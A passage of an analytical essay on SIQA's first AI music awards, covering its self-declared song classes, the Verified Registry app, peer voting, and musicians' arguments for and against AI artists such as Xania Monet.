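This affects a statistic SIQA uses to defend the whole field. In the first quarter, makers classed 48.4% of submissions as AI-Assisted, 33% as hybrid and 19.2% as fully generated. (These add up to slightly more than 100%.) The AI Musicpreneur reported this as 81% of creators being meaningfully involved in their music, which counts every hybrid, whatever AI did besides the singing. SIQA's mid-year figure for "meaningful human creative contribution" was 86%.

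Makers classify their own songs and SIQA has people review the declarations, but a reviewer can't easily tell from a finished track who wrote the words. Some of the declarations are also hard to reconcile. Suno, which normally returns a complete arrangement with vocals, was used in 90.4% of productions in the first quarter. Yet for 717 submissions from March, makers reported AI vocals on 66.2% of tracks and AI arrangement on only 15.3%. A musician can give Suno a recording to work from, which would explain part of the gap in vocals. The arrangement figure is so low that many makers probably understood the question differently from how SIQA intended.

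One winning song, "Influence" by Aries Ivory and Eric Bellinger, changed class. It was AI-Assisted when it reached No. 88 on the chart in the first quarter, but in November it won Best Human+AI Hybrid Song. SIQA may have corrected an earlier mistake, or the makers may have declared the song differently the second time. The change matters for the prizes because songs compete only against others in their class.

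### What the registry and the app can identify

SIQA launched its Verified Registry and an iPhone app, SIQA Verified, on 10 September 2026. Artists register a song and its class, and anyone can look it up. The slogan is "Verified, Not Flagged". SIQA objects to the way the industry finds AI tracks after release and flags, disputes or removes them. It would rather artists declared their use of AI in advance and used the result as a credential. This is a reasonable offer to honest artists, who might otherwise have to answer an accusation from a streaming service.

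The app relies on audio fingerprinting, the technique that Shazam uses to name a song playing in a bar. Systems of this kind usually work in four steps:

1. The software measures which pitches are loudest at each moment of a short recording and keeps only the strongest peaks, which tend to survive background noise and a poor microphone.
2. It pairs peaks that are close together in time and turns each pair into a short code. The code stores the two pitches and the gap between them.
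3. It searches a database that holds the same sort of codes for every song on file.
4. If many codes match a single song, and they occur at the same intervals as in the original, the software displays what the database has on that song.

SIQA's app gets a song's class from its database entry, not from the sound. The app will find no match for an unregistered song, whether it was made with Suno or is a recording of a woman singing with a guitar. A blank result means only that the song isn't in the registry. Even a second version that Suno generated from the same lyrics and prompt would need its own entry, because its peaks would be different.

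Someone who wants to pass off an AI singer as a real one has every reason to stay out of SIQA's registry, and SIQA's app can't catch them. Catching them takes another kind of software, which looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. Richwine and Ross's description of SIQA's products as tools to identify songs made with AI is therefore too broad, as is SIQA's promise of "a single source of truth".

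If a maker declares the wrong class and the reviewer misses it, the app will give the wrong answer to every listener who looks up the song.

### Nominations and votes

Any artist with a verified place in the registry could vote, Lawrence reported, but not for their own work. SIQA had announced the registry only nine weeks before the ceremony, so its earliest members chose the winners. The vote also gave artists a reason to join the registry, a new SIQA product.

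Neither Lawrence nor Richwine and Ross gave the number of voters, and it is unclear how SIQA chose the nominees. If every artist who submitted a song to the chart between January and August had joined the registry, and nobody else had, there would have been between 886 and 1,714 voters, depending on how many artists submitted in both periods. The real number could easily be much lower. In a category with five nominees and 200 votes, an act could win with 41, and a few friends' votes could decide the result.

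Monet's *Unfolded* came out in August 2025, 15 months before it won album of the year and almost six months before SIQA had a chart. The eligibility period must therefore have been well over a year, if the awards set a starting date at all. Annual music awards typically consider about 12 months of releases. A first edition has a fair reason to reach further back, and the longer period let in the song and the album that had made Monet famous.

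The ban on voting for oneself is sensible but harder to enforce in AI music than elsewhere, because one person can run several AI artists, each with a different face and voice, and could use one to vote for another. SIQA can prevent this only if it knows who is behind every act. It may well know, even if the public doesn't. The company could know who makes Slime Dot, for instance.

Peer voting is normal in music. The music professionals in the Recording Academy choose the Grammy winners, for example. An advantage of the Future Sound Awards' panel of judges was that everyone could see who made the decision. But AI artists know from experience how hard it is to get a good vocal out of a music generator. They also share an interest in making their field look respectable, which might incline them towards an act the public has already heard of.

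*What Should Music Awards Recognize in the Age of AI?* (2026), a guest column published by Hypebot a month before the ceremony, argued that awards organisations need transparency. SIQA asks its artists to disclose a good deal about how they made their songs. If SIQA published the number of voters and the turnout, that would be a comparable disclosure about its own part in the awards.

### How independent the awards are

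SIQA says it "charts, verifies, and recognizes" AI artists. The three activities support each other commercially. Artists submit songs to get on the chart and join the registry to vote, and the awards attract more artists to both. SIQA benefits when AI artists become famous, so it both promotes and judges AI music. Billboard has also given artists awards for success on its own charts. But Billboard ranks songs across the whole music business using data from labels and streaming services, whereas SIQA deals with a few hundred artists who supply much of the information about themselves.

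In such a small field, the same people often have several roles. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, also runs a company called dai+drm. SIQA named him as the only panellist when it announced the summit where Monet later won album of the year. At the ceremony, he presented the award for Best AI Country Artist and criticised iHeartRadio for dropping Monet. "That's not cool," he told the audience, according to Lawrence.

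Murphy's presence on its own is weak evidence of a special relationship with SIQA. Few people have taken an AI artist to radio, so he is an obvious person to invite. Georgetown University also included him in a list of music and legal figures, alongside the general counsel of Universal Music Group and a lawyer from the US Copyright Office. He presented an award in a genre where Monet wasn't competing. Still, a nominee's manager had a prominent place in the programme, and SIQA had advertised a Monet performance two months earlier, so it would have been awkward for the company if Monet had won nothing.

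Hallwood Media's ties to both Monet and will.i.am raise a similar question. SIQA seems to have chosen the Visionary Award recipient itself, and if so, the peer-voting rules are no evidence that the choice was impartial. There is an innocent explanation here too, since Hallwood moved into AI music earlier than most of its rivals, and will.i.am is a celebrity who has founded technology companies as well as making hits. A full list of sponsors would show whether Hallwood or Suno helped pay for the event. No account of the awards suggests that either did.

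The results are some evidence against favouritism. Lawrence had wondered beforehand whether artists would vote for acts already on top of the charts, and concluded that at the top of the ballot they did. That is true of Billboard's charts, where Monet made history, but less true of SIQA's. Thompsxn Therapy, a gospel act from Houston, was No. 1 on the Top 100 AI Songs for seven of its first nine weeks but won neither of the gospel awards. The Warner artist then led for fourteen weeks. Monet, who is on Hallwood, was No. 1 for at most eight of the first 29 weeks, and perhaps none.

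"Love Notes", which beat Monet to Best AI R&B Song, had climbed from No. 10 to No. 2 on SIQA's chart in the first quarter. So the voters agreed with the chart only some of the time. Monet's three big wins can be explained without any help from SIQA. The voters were AI artists, and Monet had an obvious advantage because she was probably the first AI act most of them had heard of.

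## The case for AI music as a creative category of its own

Richwine and Ross reported that presenters and winners at the Mayan described AI music as part of a new genre and said it takes real artistry as well as hours of prompting. Before SIQA's charts launched, Interspace Music described them as treating AI music as a "distinct creative category". These claims differ, because a prize can have its own category without rewarding a genre. Supporters back them with four arguments, about the history of instruments, the work involved, access for people without training, and fair competition.

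### New instruments and old complaints

According to Lawrence, Watson and Hout opened the ceremony by arguing that the synthesizer, the drum machine and Auto-Tune had each drawn the complaint that the result "wasn't real music".

Synthesizers did face hostility from musicians. They replaced several orchestral players on Barry Manilow's UK tour in January 1982. That May the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", according to MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*. An executive committee passed a resolution for a ban later that year, but it never became official policy. Hardly anyone enforced the ban, and the union dropped it in 1997.

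The hosts left out the union's main complaint, which was about jobs. The union did say that music was "being threatened as an artform", according to Q107's *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s*, but its members were mostly worried about work for violinists and trumpet players. Their worry had some basis, since an instrument can make real music and still put people out of work. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?* reported that synthesizers had replaced the string section in a New York musical and an electronic keyboard had replaced the orchestra in a Washington opera.

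The hosts' three examples also do much less than a music generator, which supplies the tune, the accompaniment and the singing. A synthesizer sounds the notes somebody plays or programs. A drum machine repeats a pattern, usually one the user has entered, though some early models came with ready-made rhythms. Auto-Tune corrects the pitch of a voice, so somebody has to sing first.

Automated instruments are closer and older precedents. In *After the Music Box*, a history of automated performance, Michaud (2019) quotes a 1737 letter in which the Duchess of Marlborough describes a machine she wants to buy, which played eight tunes and which "the most ignorant person" could operate. Michaud also describes a concert in Donaueschingen, Germany, in the 1920s, where a reproducing piano played a dozen pieces with nobody at the keyboard. A reviewer noted "an uneasy pause" while the audience wondered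 whether to clap. They then clapped and called for an encore, which the piano played exactly as before. According to Michaud, audiences tend to distrust each new machine of this kind until its users have worked out what it is good for.

The player piano is a precedent for music without a performer, but people still composed the music on its rolls. Laurie Spiegel, a pioneer of electronic music, is the best source on software that helps to compose. In the 1970s she wrote a program that generated chord progressions modelled on Bach's chorales. People often accused her of dehumanizing music. In Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026), Spiegel said that writing prompts was "at the very first stage of becoming an art form". She compared it to writing notes on staff paper and getting back something you hadn't expected. She said playing an instrument was quite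 different because a player shapes the sound from moment to moment in response to feeling.

Spiegel's comparison with staff paper overstates how much a prompt specifies. A score specifies which notes to play and for how long, whereas a prompt like "soulful vocals" leaves those choices to the software. Her own program is also an imperfect precedent, because she studied the chorales and wrote the rules herself, while a Suno user relies on patterns that a company's software learned from other people's recordings.

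The analogy does show that sceptics can't dismiss an AI song just because the method is new or a machine performs it, since people made the same objections to music that almost everyone now accepts. But it doesn't show that AI songs are good, or that prompting is like playing an instrument. The history is also selective, because people remember the inventions that overcame mockery and forget the ones that deserved it.

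### Taste and hours of work

J. Frequency, who shared the award for best collaboration, told Richwine and Ross that what AI artists do behind the scenes is "hard work, contrary to popular belief". Drake Murphy was responding to a world "where everybody calls AI fake" when he gave his assurance about the human behind Slime Dot.

The best argument for this view compares AI artists to record producers. A producer may not play a note on an album and still deserve much of the credit for it, for knowing which take to keep and when the chorus was dragging. An AI artist who listens to 60 versions of a song and keeps one is using some of the same judgement. But a producer chooses between takes by musicians, who get credit for their playing, while choosing may be the only musical work a person does on an AI-generated track.

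Hours of work don't make someone an author. A person could spend a month in record shops looking for the perfect sad song, and need patience and taste to find it, but they wouldn't have written it. A songwriter can write a good tune in ten minutes. US copyright law doesn't reward effort for its own sake either.

Shamielle Alston, who founded the Academy of Emerging Music Arts & Sciences, proposed a better test in the Hypebot column. She contrasted someone who presses a button and accepts the first result with someone who rewrites the lyrics, decides on structure and phrasing, rejects dozens of outputs and edits what is left. Both used AI, but she doubted they had performed the same creative act. To tell them apart, she asked, among other things, who can explain why the finished work sounds the way it does, which is harder to fake than a number of hours.

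Another way to apply Alston's idea is to imagine changing one of the maker's decisions and ask how much the song would change. If Jones had written about something other than her father, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" would be a different song. If she had typed "soft guitar" instead of "light guitar", the song might have changed no more than it would between two versions from the same prompt. By this measure, her claim to the words is very strong, but her claim to the guitar part is weak. A musician who hums a melody into Suno, or cuts up the output and rearranges it, would have a stronger claim to the music.

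Alston also pointed out that as the software improves, a polished recording reveals less about the person who made it. That is a problem for any AI music award. SIQA's voters could hear how good a track sounded, but unless they knew the maker, they had little beyond a self-declared class to judge how much of the quality came from Suno.

### People with stories and no training

Among the nominees who had stories to tell but lacked some musical skills, Ava Bently's maker has the most sympathetic case. She lost her singing voice to surgery, so it would be unkind and wrong to tell her she should have practised more.

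Jones's manager, Romel Murphy, made a broader version of the argument on CNN. "Society has a norm for singers," he said in remarks that Stereogum quoted, and the norm covers both voice and looks. He presented the avatar as a way for people to connect with Jones's words whether or not she fits that norm. But Monet has a conventionally beautiful voice and a face designed for the part. The avatar helped Jones because it fits the norm, which doesn't help a woman with an unusual voice who wants to sing as herself.

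Stereogum's writer conceded that being unable to sing is "a real barrier", but objected that the industry uses people like Jones "to put human faces on a creepy, extractive phenomenon" that makes money for rich investors. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about access, because Jones can now make songs she couldn't have made before, even if investors profit from her story.

The access argument has a different weakness. It is a good reason to let people make and release songs, but not to put those songs in a separate category. MusicRadar credits electronic instruments and software with also opening up music to people who can't "move a bow in the right way", and nobody gives those people their own chart. If the aim is to let a poet from Mississippi reach R&B listeners, the natural place for her songs is among other R&B songs.

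Supporters praise music generators because anyone can use them, but they also ask for respect because using them well is difficult. Both can be true, as in photography, where anyone can take a picture but only a few people reliably take good ones. To test whether AI music is similar, someone could give ten experienced users and ten beginners the same lyrics and software, then ask listeners to rate the results without knowing who made them. If the experienced users did clearly better, that would be much stronger evidence of skill than the winners' testimony.

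### Letting like compete with like

The case for separate competition starts with a difference in production. Jones could put out dozens of songs in one summer without booking a studio or resting a voice. A singer who makes one album every two years could reasonably feel that the two of them should not compete for the same award.

Some people who dislike AI music also want it to have its own category. When Billboard posted an article about AI in country music on Instagram, some commenters wanted only human artists to chart, while others called for a separate system for AI songs, according to The 100 Percenters. SIQA offers such a system, and so does another company, whose AI-only chart, AIM 25, opened for submissions in July 2026 at $10 a song. The company promises AI artists "a real home" and insists that they "are not fake artists". Its founders want AI artists to get recognition, whereas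 the commenters want to keep AI songs off the charts that human artists use.

It is doubtful that a separate chart compares like with like. In SIQA's genre categories, a song with a poet's own lyrics could compete against one with lyrics generated entirely by software. Alston wrote that if people put such different work in one bucket "simply because AI was involved, we lose information that matters". The poet's song may well differ less from an ordinary pop record with a programmed backing than from the song with software-generated lyrics.

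Music presented as human-made may also involve AI. Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, told Science Friday that a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they now use Suno in writing sessions. Many of them thought that songs on the Hot 100 probably already contained undisclosed AI material. A chart for human music would therefore depend, like SIQA's, on what people chose to admit.

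Separate competitions make the most sense for songs that a person only prompted and songs that a band played in a room. But SIQA reported that fewer than a fifth of its first-quarter submissions were fully generated, so most of its artists work between these extremes.

### A genre or a way of making records

A musical genre consists of shared habits in rhythm, harmony, singing and subject matter, and the people who know those habits and argue about them. Listeners can usually recognise a genre by ear. A production method is a way of making a recording, and the same method can be used in almost any genre.

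On that distinction, AI music looks like a method. The awards themselves divide by R&B, country, gospel, hip-hop and rock. So do the submissions to SIQA's charts, for which The AI Musicpreneur gave these first-quarter shares:

| Genre | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| R&B/soul | 31.7% |
| Pop | 12.4% |
| Hip-hop/rap | 10.9% |
| Rock/alternative | 10.7% |
| Country | 9.9% |
| Gospel | 8.7% |

These six familiar genres account for 84% of the total. The country songs and the rap came mostly from the same software, Suno. Simpson heard 1990s R&B in Monet's music, which suggests good imitation but is little evidence of a new style. Robinson thought AI was doing best in fairly formulaic genres, where a realistic song is easier to make. If so, AI songs have succeeded so far by following old conventions closely.

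The history of the Grammys supports the same conclusion. The Recording Academy first gave an award for rap in 1989, about a decade after "Rapper's Delight" showed that rap could be a hit. Rap had its own vocal style and its own audience, and people could recognize it without seeing the studio equipment. Even then, the academy didn't televise the award, and several nominees boycotted the ceremony, including the winners, DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince.

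Electronic music is the more revealing comparison because it is named for its equipment. Wendy Carlos's *Switched-On Bach*, played on a Moog synthesizer, won the Grammy for best classical album in 1970. Voters treated it as classical music rather than as a synthesizer record. The Grammys did not add a category for dance recordings until 1998, or one for electronic and dance albums until 2005. By then synthesizers had been common for decades, and club music had developed its own styles and stars.

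A method of making music can become a creative category, however. Vocaloid is singing software for which users write the words and melody. Michaud describes two thousand people in New York singing along to a hologram, and argues that Vocaloid's online users and concert crowds have created a new type of performance. AI music could develop in a similar way. Slime Dot's songs about being unreal are a small step towards giving it a subject of its own. Another possible subject is heavy machinery. Dee Peterschmidt of Science Friday kept seeing AI songs online that explain how it works. These songs are probably closer to a new genre than a ballad that could pass for a record from 1996.

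Supporters can defend a prize for AI music without calling it a genre. The Grammys have honoured remixers since 1998, and a remix can be of almost any kind of song. An award for the best use of a music generator would make just as much sense, provided the voters knew what each entrant had done.

### Supporters who want to be in the main competition

Romel Murphy, who was on the stage, wanted Monet on ordinary R&B stations next to human singers, not in a separate category. He accused iHeartRadio, which had dropped Monet, of trying to "gate-keep what fans and what people are listening to". Gatekeeping is a large part of a radio programmer's job, since programmers turn away most of the songs that labels send them, but Murphy objected to iHeartRadio's reason for dropping Monet.

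Eric Bellinger went further in his acceptance speech for Aries Ivory. He argued that music had no rules before AI, and "just because there's AI, I don't think the rules should start right now", Lawrence reported. But music did have rules before AI. In 1990 the Recording Academy took back Milli Vanilli's Grammy because the duo hadn't sung on their own record. Bellinger's prize also exists only because SIQA wrote a rule about what counts as a hybrid. His argument is stronger if he meant that nobody should tell artists which tools to use.

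Bellinger has a financial interest in that freedom. He has signed two AI artists, writes all their material and owns them as assets, according to The Morning Hustle's *Eric Bellinger Opens Up About New Album, Grief, and AI Music*. In 2024 he was already lending his voice to the AI models of a start-up, Hooky (People of Color in Tech, 2024). He also gives an artistic reason in a podcast clip that iHeart published, saying the virtual artists let him explore other vocal styles while keeping his own voice.

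will.i.am seems to expect AI performers to join the mainstream. On the red carpet at the 2026 Grammys he predicted that it was "probably one of the last years" without robots there, according to The Playground's *will.i.am Claims the 2026 Grammys Could Be One of the Last* (2026). He is not simply a cheerleader, since he has also offered advice on how to be "AI-proof", as Complex reported. His prediction is about who will turn up at the Grammys, and it leaves open whether AI music should have prizes of its own.

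Alston also wants AI music to be part of a general competition. Her academy's new Ellison Awards are open to AI work directed by a person, but she wrote in Hypebot that she didn't want them to become known as "AI music awards".

The two aims are compatible if AI music can compete in existing categories as well as its own. OutKast's *Speakerboxxx/The Love Below* won the Grammys for both best rap album and album of the year in 2004, so having a rap category didn't confine rappers to it. Similarly, Monet could top SIQA's chart and still compete for a place on R&B radio, with her songs labeled as AI music.

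They conflict if the separate category exists because AI songs and human songs aren't comparable. A broadcaster can accept that reasoning and conclude that AI songs belong on another station. SIQA's registry would make the exclusion easier, because a programmer who wanted to avoid AI artists could look up those who had openly registered.

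## The case musicians make against AI artists

Romel Murphy wants radio stations to treat Monet like any other R&B singer. Several R&B musicians had argued that they shouldn't a year before the awards, soon after Hallwood signed her. In their posts, they complained about effort, honesty, race and money. Jones has better answers to some of these complaints than to others.

### Kehlani and the missing work

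In a September 2025 TikTok video, Kehlani, whose song "Folded" earned a Grammy nomination, criticized the Hallwood deal. The singer complained that an AI artist had a multimillion-dollar contract and a top-five R&B album "and the person is doing none of the work". Complex's *Kehlani and SZA Blast AI Musician's $3 Million Record Deal* quoted the video at length. When some commenters wrote that God had anointed Monet, Kehlani replied, "Baby that is a computer," according to Hot 97's *Kehlani Slams $3 Million Deal For AI Artist Xania Monet*.

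Kehlani's claim that Jones does "none of the work" is wrong, because Jones writes the lyrics. Simpson's *Nothing and no one on Earth will ever be able to justify* quotes Murphy's reply that Monet's music is "real R&B" and "there's an artist behind it". Jones told CBS that people have "different ways of putting in work". Kehlani's complaint is much stronger if it refers to the musical work, which Suno did.

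The rapper Freddie Gibbs objects instead to artists using AI to write lyrics. He told an interviewer that he had been in studios where rappers got ChatGPT to write theirs, Complex reported. His objection would not apply to Jones, who writes her own lyrics.

Kehlani also objected that people who make songs with AI "don't ever have to credit anyone", according to a version of the remarks quoted in *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, an article on Monet in a New York University law journal. A session guitarist normally gets a credit on a record, but the guitarists whose playing was used to train a music generator to produce "light guitar" do not. Neither Jones's point about the lyrics nor Murphy's point about the artist answers this objection.

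Jones had told CBS that she still loved Kehlani's music. Six weeks later, on 19 December 2025, Monet released "Say My Name With Respect", with a video that includes a clip of Kehlani criticising the deal. Complex's *AI Singer Xania Monet Hits Back at Kehlani and Jermaine Dupri* read the song as accusing Kehlani of jealousy. "You say I ain't real / You say I don't create," Monet sings. The lyric blurs the dispute because "I" could mean Monet or Jones. If it means Monet, the critics are right on both counts, but if it means Jones, she is real and they are only partly right that she doesn't create.

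Victoria Monét, another R&B singer, had a more personal grievance. She told Vanity Fair she found it hard to believe that nobody had used her name in a prompt. None of the six prompts Jones showed on CBS named an artist, but all six were for one song. Monét also worried that people would confuse her with Xania Monet, which could happen whatever Jones typed. Hallwood had not commented when Okine (2025) wrote *Victoria Monét criticizes AI artist Xania Monet*.

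### Singing as a skill

Kehlani said AI diminishes the hard work of people who do everything themselves. Gayle King made a similar point when she told Jones, "But you can't sing."

The argument has two parts, and the first is about skill. A singer spends years learning to control breath, pitch and tone, and makes hundreds of small choices in a single take. A difficult high note impresses people partly because they know it is difficult, but a music generator produces one as easily as a low note. Jones can reject a recording and ask for another, but she can't choose to delay a word in the middle of a line.

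The second part of the musicians' case is that a live singer is present with the audience. A singer on stage can hear the room go quiet and sing more softly, and the audience knows that the singer might miss the note. At the Mayan, Eric Bellinger sang the vocals that Lawrence called exceptional, and he sang them live.

Murphy told CNN that "AI doesn't replace the artist", and pointed out that children are still drawn to the songs of Michael Jackson and Prince, who are dead. Stereogum called this confusing, but the argument has some merit. Most people know most singers only from recordings, which can move listeners who will never see the singer in person, although Jackson and Prince had to sing to make theirs.

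Avatars can also draw a crowd. Simpson called Abba Voyage the only successful avatar concert so far, which overlooks the Vocaloid shows. Simpson also noted that it had not recouped its costs, on a budget of $175 million, after more than three years. Abba's avatars also represent four people who made the original records.

Murphy's other defence was that Monet's song was "resonating with the masses", as WDEF's *AI Artist Xania Monet Debuts On Adult R&B Airplay Chart* reported. Kehlani, however, was complaining about how Jones got that result. Stereogum argued that if an avatar could pass for the music on adult R&B stations, that was "an indictment of those stations" and their formulaic playlists. But if so, some human singers on those playlists offered little that a machine couldn't imitate.

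The argument from skill is a good reason to reserve singing prizes for people who sing, but a much weaker reason to deny Jones recognition as a lyricist.

### The Milli Vanilli comparison

On 6 November 2025, the day after Jones's interview, the producer Jermaine Dupri posted the best-known attack on Monet, which EDGE Media Network's *Jermaine Dupri Sparks Industry Debate* reported. He wrote that Milli Vanilli had lost their Grammy because they weren't the voices on their record, and asked how they were any different from the "people who can't even sing, creating songs for a fake person" whom the industry was about to accept.

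Milli Vanilli were Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, two young men living in Munich. Their producer, Frank Farian, hired other singers, including Charles Shaw, John Davis and Brad Howell, to perform on the records, and had Pilatus and Morvan mime on stage. The duo's album sold about seven million copies. They won the Grammy for best new artist in February 1990 and lip-synced at the ceremony.

Shaw told a reporter in December 1989 that he was one of the real singers. Farian allegedly paid him $150,000 to retract the claim, according to Stereogum's *30 Years Ago Milli Vanilli Won The Only Grammy That's Ever Been Revoked*. In November 1990, Farian fired the duo and revealed the deception himself.

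The Recording Academy then withdrew the award, which it had never done before, citing an incorrect label credit in a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Grammy Award Stripped From Milli Vanilli*. The academy's president, Michael Greene, said that "packaging" groups was part of the music industry but misleading labels were unacceptable. The album credited the vocals to "Rob and Fab", which Greene called "just absolutely false" in the Los Angeles Times' *'Pact With the Devil'*. Academy members based their votes on credits supplied by the record companies, so Greene doubted that they had cast an informed vote, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Milli Vanilli to Forfeit Best New Artist Grammy*. He had asked the duo's label, Arista, about rumours he had heard, and it had dismissed them as malicious. Pilatus and Morvan maintained that people at the label knew, which Arista denied.

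The academy therefore punished a false credit, not an inability to sing. The two men even sang a few lines of their hit at their news conference to prove they could. Dupri conflates the two complaints in his post.

The charge of false credit is fairly weak against Monet. News reports had named both Jones and Suno seven weeks before Dupri's post. Everyone who voted in SIQA's awards knew that no woman called Xania Monet had sung "How Was I Supposed to Know?", so by Greene's reasoning her prizes are valid.

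But the truth can be public without reaching the people who hear the song. Shaw's claim was in print two months before the 1990 Grammys, and Milli Vanilli won anyway. Someone who hears Monet on the car radio won't learn about Suno unless the presenter mentions it. An openly declared AI singer doesn't deceive people who have seen the declaration, but Jones can't be sure how many of Monet's listeners have seen it.

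Milli Vanilli also wronged the people who sang, since the album listed Davis and Shaw only as background vocalists and left Howell out. Monet's records used no session singers, so none lost a credit this way. The nearest equivalents are the singers whose recordings were used to train Suno to produce a soulful voice. Applied to them, Dupri's comparison becomes Kehlani's complaint about credit, and it is a better argument against Suno than against Jones.

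The two cases are also similar in who took the blame. Michigan Public's *Milli Vanilli used to be Grammys poison… but not anymore* (2025), an article by NPR's Stephen Thompson, points out that Pilatus, Morvan and the academy suffered most of the public shaming, although Farian was more responsible. Jones has likewise faced more personal criticism than the companies that supplied and promoted the voice. On 7 November 2025, the day after Dupri's post, Morvan received a new Grammy nomination for narrating the audiobook of his memoir.

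### Makers who hide

Dupri's comparison suits some other acts better. In May 2026 a picture of Slime Dot with Drake spread on Instagram, and *GQ*'s South African edition interviewed the rapper by direct message. Whoever runs the account answered in character. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* called the answers a direct denial of being an AI artist. The AI Musicpreneur's *Slime Dot* more accurately called them a deflection, since the reply was that "the truth doesn't matter these days".

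Slime Dot's accounts contained clues that the artist was not a real woman. They used the hashtags #aimusic and #suno, and the Instagram biography read "Slime Dot sim". But the photograph and the interview were persuasive enough that even The AI Musicpreneur repeated *GQ*'s claim that Slime Dot was real.

Anonymity isn't dishonest in itself. Musicians have long worn masks and used invented names, and a maker can stay private while disclosing that the voice is synthetic. The prizes Slime Dot won at the Mayan had "AI" in their names, so the voters weren't misled, even though they may not have known who they were voting for.

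Nobody can check who speaks for an anonymous act. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed psychedelic rock band, drew millions of streams in 2025 before it turned out to be a "synthetic music project". A man who claimed to belong to the band discussed its use of AI with Rolling Stone, then admitted he had made it all up to fool journalists, according to WGBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025).

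The closest recent parallel to Milli Vanilli involves a rapper who uses his own face. In the summer of 2026 "Rubberz", by Fenix Flexin of the Los Angeles group Shoreline Mafia, reached No. 58 on the Hot 100. It is a synth-pop song in a vaguely British voice, and for months he insisted that he had improvised it in the studio. The evidence against him built up in stages, which Stereogum set out in *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz"* (2026):

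1. The producer Medasin used a music generator called Treblo to reproduce the song's vocal style, and found Treblo's former name, Sonauto, in the filename of an early snippet.
2. Fenix Flexin posted the song's stems, the separate tracks for vocals, drums and so on, as proof that he had recorded it.
3. Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into stems.
4. Treblo released a tool for detecting its own output, with a stated false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000. It rated "Rubberz" as "very likely Treblo".

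Days later, Fenix Flexin wrote that he had "never said I didn't use AI", only that it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (Catlin, 2026). Medasin believes Fenix Flexin layered his own voice over Treblo's to make the song look legitimate. If Medasin is right, Fenix Flexin took credit for singing that wasn't his, which is much closer to what Pilatus and Morvan did than anything Jones has done.

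Tyga, who also admitted to using AI on an album, said he kept quiet at first because disclosing it would have been like a magician explaining his tricks. Unlike a magician's audience, which knows it is watching a trick, Tyga's listeners had not been told that he used AI.

### Digital blackface

Critics of AI music call the use of synthetic Black voices and images for profit "digital blackface." The term refers to the American minstrel shows of the 19th century, in which white performers blackened their faces and imitated Black speech and song for paying audiences. Six days after the awards, Monaheng (2026) listed digital blackface among the industry's concerns in *The AI Music 'Revolution' Is Getting Stranger by the Day*.

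The R&B singer SZA has made the racial argument most forcefully. When Hallwood signed Jones, SZA asked "why devalue our music" and suspected that nobody would do the same to another genre. In June 2026, after she found her songs listed in datasets used to train music generators, she wrote that she hadn't heard "a white AI song yet" and asked why AI music was so disproportionately Black. Allen (2026) reported the posts in *SZA Urges Black Musicians to Reject AI*.

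The first part of SZA's claim is wrong if taken literally. Breaking Rust had topped a country sales chart the previous autumn, and Stereogum thought "Rubberz" sounded like an imitation of Morrissey. The second part has better support, since R&B and soul made up almost a third of the songs submitted to SIQA in early 2026, about three times country's share. But some makers of AI music are Black songwriters, including Jones. The imbalance could come from outsiders profiting from Black music, or from Black songwriters adopting the software early.

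The charge of blackface is that someone puts on a Black identity that isn't theirs and earns money that should go to Black artists. The usual example is FN Meka, a virtual rapper that Capitol Records signed in 2022 and dropped within days, after activists objected to its stereotypes of Black people.

Neither complaint fits Jones well. She is a Black woman writing about her own father, and she signed the contract herself. Monet's face isn't hers, but flattering invented personas are ordinary in pop. This defence depends entirely on who Jones is, though, as King showed by asking about makers outside the culture. The public can't apply the same test to Slime Dot, whose maker could be anyone.

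The first complaint is weaker against Suno, the company that owns the generator, because Suno doesn't pose as a Black singer. It sells subscriptions that let customers produce a "soulful" voice, whether or not they have any connection to the culture that the voice imitates. The second complaint is more serious. If Suno's software learned that sound from Black singers who received nothing, the company profits from their work even when the customer is Jones, a Black poet from Mississippi. Her life story can justify her own use of the voice without resolving what Suno owes those singers.

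SZA also criticized Suno, claiming that the producer Diplo, who is white, owns part of the company and was trying to train its AI on "the best and brightest black minds". *SZA Torches 'Disgusting' AI Music, Claims Diplo Is Training Models* (Kaloi, 2026) quotes her telling other musicians, "Do not give away your vibranium," a reference to the precious metal that an African kingdom guards from outsiders in *Black Panther*. Her warning covers writers who agree to take part as well as those whose songs are copied without permission. A writer might be paid fairly for helping to train a music generator and still leave other Black writers facing a stronger competitor.

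A.D. Carson, a rapper and professor at the University of Virginia, takes the worry further on his album *After the Fire*, which he made without AI. He imagines a future in which avatars of dead rappers headline concerts, as Cole (2026) described in *How Could AI and Emerging Technology Change Hip-Hop as We Know It?* In that future, the owners of a Black voice no longer need a living Black artist, whereas Monet's owners still need Jones, at least for the words.

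### Training and lost work

The producer Kenneth Blume, formerly known as Kenny Beats, made two further accusations in a post that Allen quoted. He couldn't imagine working at a company that was "stealing from countless struggling musicians" and "obliterating the work and dreams of artists". On this view, the companies copy musicians' recordings without paying, then sell a product that competes with those musicians. If he is right, good lyrics don't answer the objection, because the same software produces the singing and playing whoever wrote the words.

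三立娛樂星聞's *首屆AI音樂獎揭曉 虛擬歌手Xania Monet奪多項大獎* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the awards, mentioned fears for the jobs of producers, engineers and songwriters as well as singers. Murphy says replacing artists is "not our goal at all", but people can lose work without anyone intending it. Jones has a better answer for her first songs. She couldn't afford a studio or a session singer in the summer of 2025, so her use of Suno probably didn't take work from anyone. That defence weakened once Hallwood signed her, because a label that can bid millions for an AI artist can also afford to hire a singer.

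## What radio, charts and the Grammys do with AI songs

On Monday 24 November 2025, stations owned by iHeartMedia, the largest radio company in the US, began adding the phrase "Guaranteed Human" to the hourly announcement of their call letters and city. iHeart's chief programming officer, Tom Poleman, explained the policy in a staff memo, available in full in RAMP's *iHeart's New Pledge*. He wrote that iHeart used no AI presenters, published no AI podcasts and did not play "AI music that features synthetic vocalists pretending to be human". Staff could still use AI for jobs like scheduling, editing and data analysis.

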